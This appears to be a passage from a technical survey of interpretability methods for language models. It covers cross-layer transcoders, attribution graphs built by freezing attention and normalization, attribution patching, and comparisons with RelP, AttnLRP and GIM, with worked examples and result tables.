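A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it reconstructs a vector from that same vector. If researchers place one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, they get two lists of features and still have to trace influence from one list to the other through thousands of nonlinear neurons. A transcoder maps the MLP's input to the MLP's output. Its only nonlinearity is f, which acts on each feature separately, so a signal travelling from one feature's decoder to another feature's encoder passes through no activation function. The only remaining nonlinear steps between them are the attention softmax and the normalization division, which Ameisen and colleagues freeze.

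Their own design is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below. They train all the layers together on the loss

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

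The first sum penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, but because tanh levels off, it penalizes a strongly active feature only a little more than a moderately active one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter and easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph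 misdescribes its mechanism.

### Making the substitute match the model

Ameisen and colleagues swap every MLP for its transcoder and call the result the replacement model. Attention and normalization run as usual, with nothing frozen. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the gap is large, because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

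A local replacement model is specific to one prompt. It freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt, and adds the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, as a constant at every layer and position. Every activation and logit then exactly equals the original model's.

This agreement is guaranteed whatever the quality of the transcoder. Even a transcoder that always output zero would achieve it, because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output. How much the error terms contribute is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to input tokens instead of error terms. In an example prompt that they publish for comparison, both local replacement models reproduced the original model's output perfectly, but the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders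 and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

### What an edge measures

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. An edge is the direct contribution of one node to another, and its formula follows from tracing a signal between them.

Suppose feature s has activation a_s and decoder vector d_s. It adds the vector a_s·d_s to the stream at its position. With patterns and scales frozen, every later attention layer transforms that vector linearly, so a single matrix J gives what arrives at the point where feature t reads. J is the frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later stream with respect to the earlier one, computed with the stop-gradients in place. Feature t then takes the dot product of what arrives with its encoder vector e_t. The edge is

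A_{s→t} = a_s · e_tᵀ J d_s

A cross-layer feature writes a different vector d_s^ℓ at each layer, so its edge adds up one such term per layer:

A_{s→t} = a_s · Σ_ℓ e_tᵀ J^ℓ d_s^ℓ

The sum runs from the feature's own layer to the last layer before t's, and J^ℓ carries a vector from layer ℓ to t.

The stop-gradient on MLP outputs restricts the edge from s to t to the direct effect of s on t. If s influences t by activating a third feature, that influence already appears in the graph as two consecutive edges, so including it in the edge from s to t would count it twice. In the terms of causal mediation analysis, an edge is a direct effect, and the other features, the attention patterns and the normalization scales are mediators held fixed.

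J looks opaque, but it expands into paths just as Elhage and colleagues' models did. At each layer between s and t, the signal either stays where it is in the residual stream or goes through a head to another position. Staying multiplies it by the identity matrix. Going through head h multiplies it by α·W_OV^h, where α is the frozen attention weight and the constant normalization scale is folded into W_OV^h. A path p is a sequence of such steps, and its matrix π_p is the product of the matrices for the steps, so

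J = Σ_p π_p

If two attention layers with 12 heads each lie between s and t, the signal can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer. That gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations, before counting the different positions the signal could pass through on the way. A backward pass adds up the contributions of all these paths without listing them.

The same tracing shows why the edges into a feature account for all of its input. The stream at the point where t reads is the token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each attention output is a linear function of earlier streams, so it can be replaced by the contributions the head copied, and those streams can be expanded in turn. The process stops at vectors that no attention layer produced, namely the token vectors, feature outputs, errors and constant biases. Each of these reaches t through a frozen Jacobian. Taking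 the dot product with e_t gives

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t} + b_t

where h_t is the feature's pre-activation, the number that it compares with its threshold, and b_t collects the constants. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a study of image-generating models, write the constant out explicitly and leave it off the graph. The equation holds for the pre-activation only. The threshold still makes the activation itself nonlinear.

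In practice, researchers compute the edges backwards from the target. Hanna and Ameisen start with the target's encoder vector. If the target is a logit, they start with that token's row of W_U minus the average row. They pass this vector back through the frozen model and take the dot product of the result with each earlier node's output. One backward pass gives every edge into that target.

### A graph with three features

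The numbers below are invented. A model reads two tokens. Feature F1 is active on the first token with strength 4, and F2 is active on the second with strength 2. Both feed F3, which is on the second token one layer later. A single attention head lies between F3 and the two earlier features, and at the second token it gives each position a weight of 0.5. The "match" is the dot product of F3's encoder vector with the source feature's decoder vector, which is first multiplied by the head's OV matrix if the signal goes through the head.

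| Source | Route | Activation | Attention weight | Match | Contribution to F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | head, from token 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| F2 | residual stream | 2 | none | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| F2 | head, from token 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Token vector | residual stream | | | | 0.4 |
| Transcoder error | residual stream | | | | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4.5, which is F3's pre-activation. The graph has a single edge of 1.4 for F2, which combines both of F2's routes. If F3's threshold is 1, F3 is active with strength 4.5.

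Suppose each unit of F3 adds 0.8 to the logit of some word, so F3's edge to the logit is 3.6. If the other edges are 0.4 directly from F1 through the head, −0.5 from F2, and a combined 0.5 from the token vector and error, the logit is 4.0. F1 contributes 0.4 of this directly and 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 through F3, for a total of 2.8.

The frozen model also predicts that if F1 falls from 4 to 2, F3's pre-activation will fall from 4.5 to 3.0 and the logit from 4.0 to 2.6. These figures are exact for the frozen model, provided no feature crosses its threshold.

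In the full model, F1 might also help determine the head's attention pattern. Suppose that halving F1 reduces the head's attention to the first token from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises its attention to the second to 0.7. F1 then contributes 2 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.9 to F3. F2's total contribution falls from 1.4 to 1.16, although F2 itself hasn't changed. F3's pre-activation is 2.16, not the 3.0 predicted from the graph. The original graph can't show this change because it has no edge for F1's effect on attention.

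Real graphs are too large to read edge by edge. Ameisen and colleagues find on the order of a hundred active features per token, and the number of edges can run into the millions on a short prompt. To decide which nodes to keep, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

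B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, F1 supplies 3.0/5.1 = 0.59 of the absolute input to F3. F3 supplies 3.6/5.0 = 0.72 of the absolute input to the logit, and F1 supplies 0.08 of it directly. F1's influence on the logit is therefore 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.59, or about 0.50. With the default settings, pruning by influence typically removes about nine nodes in ten and lowers the measured completeness of the explanation by about 20%. The calculation discards signs, so it ranks nodes by the size of their influence, regardless of whether they raise or lower the logit.

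### What freezing gains

Ameisen and colleagues say that freezing makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". With the attention patterns frozen, there is no interaction between values and attention weights to divide up. The contributions to a pre-activation add up, and the order in which the researcher considers them doesn't matter.

The result is well defined only for a given transcoder and a given set of frozen quantities. On one published prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Both graphs decompose the same output exactly, so we can't use exactness to tell which is closer to what the model does.

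The method also doesn't require the researcher to choose a comparison prompt or an average, as activation patching does, because an attribution edge always compares a feature's actual activation with zero. This baseline is natural for sparse features, which are at zero on most tokens. It is less natural for the token vectors and error terms, since no real prompt contains a token whose vector is zero.

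Graphs also take little compute once the transcoder exists. One backward pass finds all the edges into a node, whereas patching takes a forward pass for each component. Hanna and Ameisen report that a full graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model they studied to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, with at most 7,500 features traced back. An ordinary gradient needs the same backward pass, so freezing doesn't make the computation faster.

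Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. With *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) could train one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

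Part of each edge also carries over to other prompts. Some of the signal from s to t stays in the residual stream the whole way, so it doesn't depend on attention patterns. Its strength is the source's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the source's decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. They used virtual weights to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features that respond to a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9, fed features for sums that end in the corresponding digit, in this case 5. The graph for the single prompt 36 + 59 had the same structure, with one path for the final digit and others for the rough size of the answer.

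Virtual weights are much harder to use outside such a narrow domain. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them that has no effect on the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these weights using statistics on which features are active together, but they note that the filtered ranking depends heavily on those statistics. The parts of an edge that go through attention still scale with the attention patterns frozen from one prompt. Freezing therefore gives an account of how features are connected that is general only where it doesn't rely on frozen attention.

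### The acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The organization is invented, so the model has to assemble the acronym from the words in the prompt.

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym, such as an A in second place. These feed both the logit and features for the whole string "DAG". The OV circuits of attention heads carry information about each word to the final position, where MLP features amplify the part about its first letter. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym began with N, and these also raise the logit.

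The arithmetic of each edge is exact, but the simplified diagram and the explanation drawn from it depend on the researchers' judgement. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalizations. The researchers merged them into one box because all three had positive edges to the same later features, and all that mattered here was that the word starts with D. They grouped the other features by hand too, after finding that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

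The prompt is a favourable case because the main thing to explain is how the model turns three words into three letters in the right order. Much of that happens after the attention heads have retrieved the words, and the graph shows this part. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a word, the features for its letter weakened as the graph predicted, but they kept attention patterns frozen in these tests too.

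The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain. This is plausible because the N is already written, so the model needs to start from the next word, and matching the N to "National" could help the attention heads find where to start. But a word would have near-zero edges in the graph whether it only affected attention patterns or the model ignored it, so telling the two apart takes another experiment.

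Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on prompts where attention is not central to the computation. They report that on other prompts, including induction and multiple-choice questions, the graphs miss the main mechanism. The successful cases show that frozen graphs can be informative, but not how often they are, because the sample isn't representative.

### Use in 2026

Frozen graphs remain standard practice, and researchers now use them beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* builds them for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which takes both images and text as input, using per-layer transcoders that keep the 48 largest activations in each layer. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, use the same edge weight in image models and also treat normalization as a fixed scaling. They trace how a model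 gets from concrete features in an icon, such as fire, to an abstract label such as "angry".

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* changes what the graph explains by replacing the output logit with the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal state. The graph then explains how the model came to represent the concept, whether or not the concept affects the next word. This is easy because a probe score, like a pre-activation, is the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector.

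Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1, a family of models that generate an image by removing noise over several steps. In the layers they studied, text and image have separate streams, and attention is the only link between them. Freezing the attention probabilities makes edges from the text stream to the image stream well defined, so the graph can measure how much each stream contributes. Averaged over 20 target features, the text stream's share of attribution fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. This matches earlier findings that such models rely on the text in early steps and make little use of it in late ones, which is some evidence that the graphs' proportions are meaningful.

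The graphs also helped choose what to edit. When FLUX.1 was asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, suppressing four features chosen with the help of a graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. When the companion features were instead chosen by how often they were active alongside the target feature, the rate was 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, this method destroyed the object more often, in 21.7% of images against 13.8%. The model recomputed its attention patterns during these edits, so the experiment tests whether frozen graphs help identify useful features to edit in an unfrozen model. It doesn't test whether the sizes of the graphs' edges are right.

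The same researchers acknowledge what the graphs leave out. Mazur and colleagues state that a graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. They also found that when the target was a feature in the image stream, the features in a pruned graph carried only 46% of its pre-activation after removing the constant, and error terms carried 30%. Draye and colleagues list frozen attention maps first among their library's limitations and call attention attribution "an important next step". Hanna and Ameisen describe direct effects as exact given the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and say that ignoring contributions to those quantities is often useful in practice.

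Hanna and Ameisen's study of rhyme also investigated what determines where a model attends. They gave Qwen-3 models the first line of a couplet, such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and examined how the models produced a rhyme for the second line. In larger models, features for the sound "-ayed" were active at the end of the first line, and attention carried them into the second line, where they promoted rhyming words. A frozen graph can show this transfer because it runs through OV circuits, but it can't show why the model attended to the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen tested that separately and found that features marking the approaching end of the second line direct attention to the position where features marking the end of the first line are active.

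## The case for freezing: better estimates than the plain gradient

Another defence of freezing is that frozen gradients often predict the result of a real intervention better than ordinary gradients do. Researchers usually want to predict the effect of large changes, such as swapping a component's output for its value on another prompt. Only the ordinary gradient is the model's true slope, but the slope at one point can be a poor guide to such changes. This defence treats a value computed with frozen components as an estimate of a total effect, so an experiment can show that the estimate is wrong.

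### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the total effect of replacing one component's activation, but it takes a separate forward pass for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single 1,024-token prompt.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from a gradient. The estimate for component n is

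(a_n^patch − a_n^orig) · ∂L/∂a_n

where a_n^orig and a_n^patch are the component's activations on the two prompts, L is the score under study (a logit difference, for example), and the gradient comes from the run that would receive the patch. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the speedup over real patching at about 30,000 times.

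Nanda intended the method to find candidates that researchers would then test with real patches. Kramár and colleagues use it the same way, ranking components by their estimates and patching them from the top down. A false positive then wastes one forward pass, but a false negative is worse because nobody checks a component ranked near the bottom.

Nanda found that the estimates for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small were good for attention heads, including their separate queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were bad for the full residual stream and the first MLP. The first MLP seems to extend the token embedding, and since there is no token halfway between "John" and "Mary", there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the two.

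### Why the slope misjudges large changes

In the running example, the frozen slope at x = 2 gave the exact effect of setting x to 0, while the full slope, which attribution patching uses, overestimated it.

The frozen slope does well here for a reason that applies to any part of the form y = s(x)·x. The frozen slope is s(x), which equals y/x, the average slope of the curve between 0 and x, whereas the full gradient is the slope at x. Integrated gradients, a well-known attribution method, computes such averages by evaluating the gradient at several points between a baseline and the input. For a single nonlinear part of this form, freezing gives the same average with only one backward pass. The match is no longer exact when several nonlinear parts feed into one another, or when the replacement value isn't zero.

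Normalization causes a different error, which surprised Nanda, who had expected patches to the residual stream near the last layer to be easy to predict because so little computation remains. The error arises because the derivative of normalization is zero along the direction of the stream itself. Suppose the final stream is (3, 1), the model divides it by its root mean square of 2.236, and the score is the first entry minus the second, which gives 0.894. If a patch replaces the stream with (1, 3), the score becomes −0.894, a change of −1.789. Freezing the normalization scale predicts this change exactly, because the two vectors have the same length, while the full gradient predicts −1.431.

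In general, let v be the original stream, v′ a replacement of the same length, w the direction that determines the score, r the normalization scale and θ the angle between v and v′. Then

true change = (w·v′ − w·v) / r

full-gradient estimate = (w·v′ − cos θ · w·v) / r

The full gradient underestimates the score that the patch removes, multiplying it by cos θ, which is 0.6 in the example. If the patch changes only one head's output, the stream's direction hardly changes, so cos θ is close to 1 and the error is tiny. If the patch replaces the whole stream, the error can be large. This fits the pattern Nanda found.

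The example favors freezing. If a patch only halved the stream, the score wouldn't change, so the full gradient would be right and the frozen one wrong. But the prompts in patching experiments usually differ by only a word or two, so their streams probably have similar lengths. Nanda suggested treating normalization factors as constants, and thought this was principled as long as the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything important.

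Kramár and colleagues studied a third source of error, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5, the estimated total is 0 and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking. Their remedy, GradDrop, also freezes part of the model. They zero the gradient through one layer at a time, which is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its original value, and average the absolute estimates over all the layers. When they drop the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 5, so the average is above 0 and the component moves back up the ranking. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer.

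They checked the cancellation explanation on three MLP neurons that GradDrop had raised from very low rankings. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. Indirect effects must therefore have cancelled most of the direct effect in these two neurons. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

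### Four treatments of the softmax

The attention softmax is harder to deal with, and researchers have tried four ways of handling it in the backward pass.

Attribution patching differentiates the attention softmax like any other function. Ali and colleagues hold the attention pattern constant. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for what comes after it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by a number greater than 1 to make the weights more even.

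A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with values of 1 and 0, so its output equals its weight on the first position. The first position's score is higher by 6, so its weight is 0.998. Patching the query makes the two scores equal, and the weight drops to 0.5.

| Treatment of the softmax | Predicted change in output |
|---|---|
| Differentiate it | −0.015 |
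| Hold the pattern constant | 0 |
| Recompute it with the patched query | −0.498 (exact) |
| Differentiate it at temperature 2 | about −0.27, before constant rescaling |

The gradient fails because the softmax has saturated. The slope there is only 0.0025, which doesn't reflect how sharply the weight would drop if the score fell far enough. Freezing the attention pattern does slightly worse than the gradient.

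The exact treatment is cheaper than it looks. For queries, Kramár and colleagues combine the queries from one run with the keys from the other, which takes about as much computation as ordinary attention. For keys, the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt length, but they found an equivalent that grows with the square. The whole correction takes less than two extra forward passes. They then multiply each change in attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight:

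estimate = Σ_k (A_k^patch − A_k^orig) · ∂L/∂A_k

In Pythia-12B, an open model, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys very low. Patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation caused the low rankings, and the correction removed a large share of the errors. So in this study, the estimates for queries and keys improved because the correction let the attention pattern respond fully, which is the opposite of freezing it.

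### When redundant positions hide a score

A gradient through the softmax can also vanish without saturation. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If either of the first two scores is removed, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. If both are removed, the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0.

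They call this attention self-repair. Self-repair in general means that other parts of a model compensate when one part is removed, and normalization can cause it too.

Their proof that the gradient nearly vanishes starts from the derivative of the softmax. Raising score a_j increases the weight s_j at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and reduces every other weight s_k at the rate s_j·s_k. Let z be the output logit and g_k its derivative with respect to weight s_k. Adding up the effects gives

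∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Each term in the sum compares position j with one other position. A term is small if the other position has little weight, or if the two positions affect the output equally. Now suppose that all positions with a weight above some small ε have the same g. Their terms cancel exactly, and what remains is at most

ε · s_j · Σ |g_j − g_k|

with the sum taken over the positions of negligible weight. In the example, g is 1, 1 and 0, so the gradient on the first score is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0.

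Raising the temperature helps by giving low-weight positions more weight. If the three weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient on the first score is 0.005. At temperature 2 the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031, about six times as much. The higher temperature applies only in the backward pass, so the model's output doesn't change.

Edin and colleagues looked for this situation in real models, among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the values of g at those positions varied by less than about 10%. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. As expected, removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

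A zero gradient is not obviously a mistake here. Removing one score leaves the output unchanged, so activation patching on that score would also return zero. Edin and colleagues defend their choice with Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier changes nothing, so when each soldier is tested separately, neither appears to have caused the death. Edin and colleagues grant that the right treatment depends on the causal question. If an earlier change would affect several interacting scores at once, one should estimate their joint effect, and otherwise the individual effect. Their method assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, which they call naive.

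The methods don't all have the same target, which matters when comparing them. Kramár and colleagues want to reproduce the results of activation patching for each component separately, while Edin and colleagues want to find components that matter jointly, including those that activation patching would miss.

### Relevance patching

The most striking numbers in favour of freezing come from relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built from attribution patching and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit's share, called its relevance, is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For a linear layer with inputs x_i and weights W_ij, the basic rule is

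R_i = Σ_j (x_i W_ij / Σ_k x_k W_kj) · R_j

Nonlinear parts don't divide up so neatly, and LRP has a special rule for each. Several of these amount to freezing a factor:

| Part | Rule | Treatment in the backward pass | Models in the RelP experiments that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | LN-rule | Hold the normalization scale constant | All |
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | Hold the activation factor constant | All |
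| Linear layer | 0-rule | Leave the gradient unchanged | All |
| Gated multiplication | Half rule | Halve the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | AH-rule | Hold the attention pattern constant | None |

RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient these rules produce, so it takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule (the last row of the table) as available, but they didn't apply it in their experiments. RelP as tested differentiates through the softmax in the usual way, so its results are evidence for freezing normalization scales and activation factors, but not for freezing attention patterns.

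They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The two prompts in a pair were the same except that the names had swapped roles. For eight models, they patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs for real, and calculated how well each estimate correlated with the measured effects:

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching / RelP |
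|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
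| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and also large for the residual stream, one of the places where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. For attention outputs, attribution patching already did well in six of the eight models, and in those six RelP changed the correlation by at most about 0.03 in either direction.

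Some of the low correlations may come from very few components. A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest values, and in GPT-2 small the first MLP has a large effect that attribution patching estimates poorly. Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for the other MLP layers in that model, so the correlation of 0.195 doesn't show that the gradient was useless for all twelve. RelP's accurate estimate for the first MLP is still an improvement.

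The results for Qwen2-7B are more worrying, because it was the largest model tested and RelP did worst on it, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62. One model can't establish a trend, and RelP did much better on Gemma2-2B. But all eight models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards, so the near-perfect correlations for GPT-2 are weak evidence that RelP would work well on larger models.

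In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the internal features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. They chose features using 300 examples and tested the resulting circuits on another 100. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, with far less computation. This is roughly what we would expect if the frozen slope approximates an average slope. However, circuits of similar quality needn't contain the same components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with a circuit-finding method based on integrated gradients and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores.

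### Frozen attention and leaving out words

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about attention patterns themselves. It compares two versions of LRP. Ali and colleagues' method holds attention patterns constant and sends all the relevance back through the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention pattern, then passes the pattern's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

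The AttnLRP paper criticizes the frozen version as unfaithful because it ignores every effect that passes through the attention weights. The paper also reports better results for AttnLRP on tests that delete or insert parts of the input in order of relevance.

You et al. used a different test. They fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, to classify sentences from movie reviews (the SST dataset) and whole reviews (IMDB). They then masked one word at a time and recorded the change in the logit, which is called leave-one-out. The model recomputed its attention after each removal. They checked how well each method had predicted these changes. They also ran a deletion test, removing words cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the method better separates important words from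 unimportant ones.

| Ranking | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, frozen attention predicted the effect of removing single words far better than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap, mostly because it better identified the words whose removal hurt the prediction most. On IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal and frozen attention had the larger deletion gap.

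The last row helps to explain why the tests disagree. Leave-one-out measures each word's individual effect exactly, but ranking words by it gives a smaller deletion gap than either version of LRP, and on IMDB the gap is less than half as large. Long reviews are repetitive, so removing one piece of praise may change little while removing all of it changes a lot. As in the firing squad example, a method that predicts the effects of single removals well can still be mediocre at predicting the effect of removing several words together.

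You and colleagues suggest two reasons why passing relevance through the softmax does harm. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still produces uniform weights, and LRP spreads relevance over them as though they reflected evidence in the input. When the scores are large but similar, the local slope is a poor guide to what happens if one of them disappears. They also tested switching off softmax propagation one layer at a time. On SST, this helped most around layers 6 and 10, while AttnLRP's rule could work better in early layers.

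So the objection holds in part. Ignoring the attention weights did not worsen predictions of what happens when one word is missing in these tests, and sometimes improved them a great deal. But a correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, and 0.26 leaves over 90%. AttnLRP also differs from the plain gradient because it halves the relevance that flows through the values, so the halving as well as the softmax may contribute to its lower score. The study covers a single architecture, and masking words can produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training.

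### Separating the changes in GIM

Edin and colleagues agree with AttnLRP that holding attention weights constant discards information that may be crucial. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), freezes normalization scales but not attention patterns. Besides using the higher softmax temperature, it halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. They justify the halving with an example in which the query is 4x and the key is 5x. At x = 3 the product is 180, so setting x to zero changes it by 180, but gradient times input gives 360, twice the actual change.

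The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits of different sizes by how much of the full model's performance they preserve. A score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching applied to connections. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM only roughly matched integrated gradients.

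On two tasks with Qwen-2.5, GIM also beat activation patching of individual connections, by 2.02 to 1.21 and by 2.47 to 0.85. Activation patching measures each connection's individual effect exactly, so GIM can't have won by estimating those effects more accurately. The obvious explanation is that it handles joint effects better. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, activation patching scored slightly higher, 2.30 to GIM's 2.24.

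To find out which of the three changes mattered, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time. For reasons of cost they did this on a simpler problem, ranking input tokens by importance, in five models and six datasets. They scored a ranking by how far the output fell as they replaced the top-ranked tokens with blanks. Averaged over all 30 combinations, the scores were:

| Version of GIM | Average score (higher is better) |
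|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 |
| Softmax temperature back to normal | 0.66 |
| Normalization scales not frozen | 0.55 |
| Gradients not halved | 0.36 |

The higher temperature, the paper's new idea, barely changed this score but helped somewhat more on a companion test that removes the lowest-ranked tokens first. Freezing normalization helped much more, though not for every model. Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored higher without it on five of the six datasets and the same on the sixth, although the companion test mostly favored freezing. The changes also reinforced one another, and frozen normalization and halved gradients together helped much more than either alone.

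The experiment doesn't include a version with frozen attention patterns, so it doesn't show whether flattening the softmax is better than freezing it. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over from tokens to circuits because the gradient calculation is the same. That seems likely for normalization but less so for the softmax, because the temperature was meant to restore credit to queries and keys, and a ranking of input tokens can look fine even if they get too little.

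### Is the omitted term small?

A frozen estimate can beat the full gradient even when freezing omits a large term, so these comparisons do not show that the omitted term is small.

A component's effect is the sum of the effect it would have with the frozen quantities held fixed and the further effect caused by their response. Freezing sets the second part to zero, while the plain gradient estimates it from the local slope. Freezing therefore gives the better estimate of the total effect whenever the gradient's estimate of the second part is off by more than the size of that part, which can happen even when the part is large.

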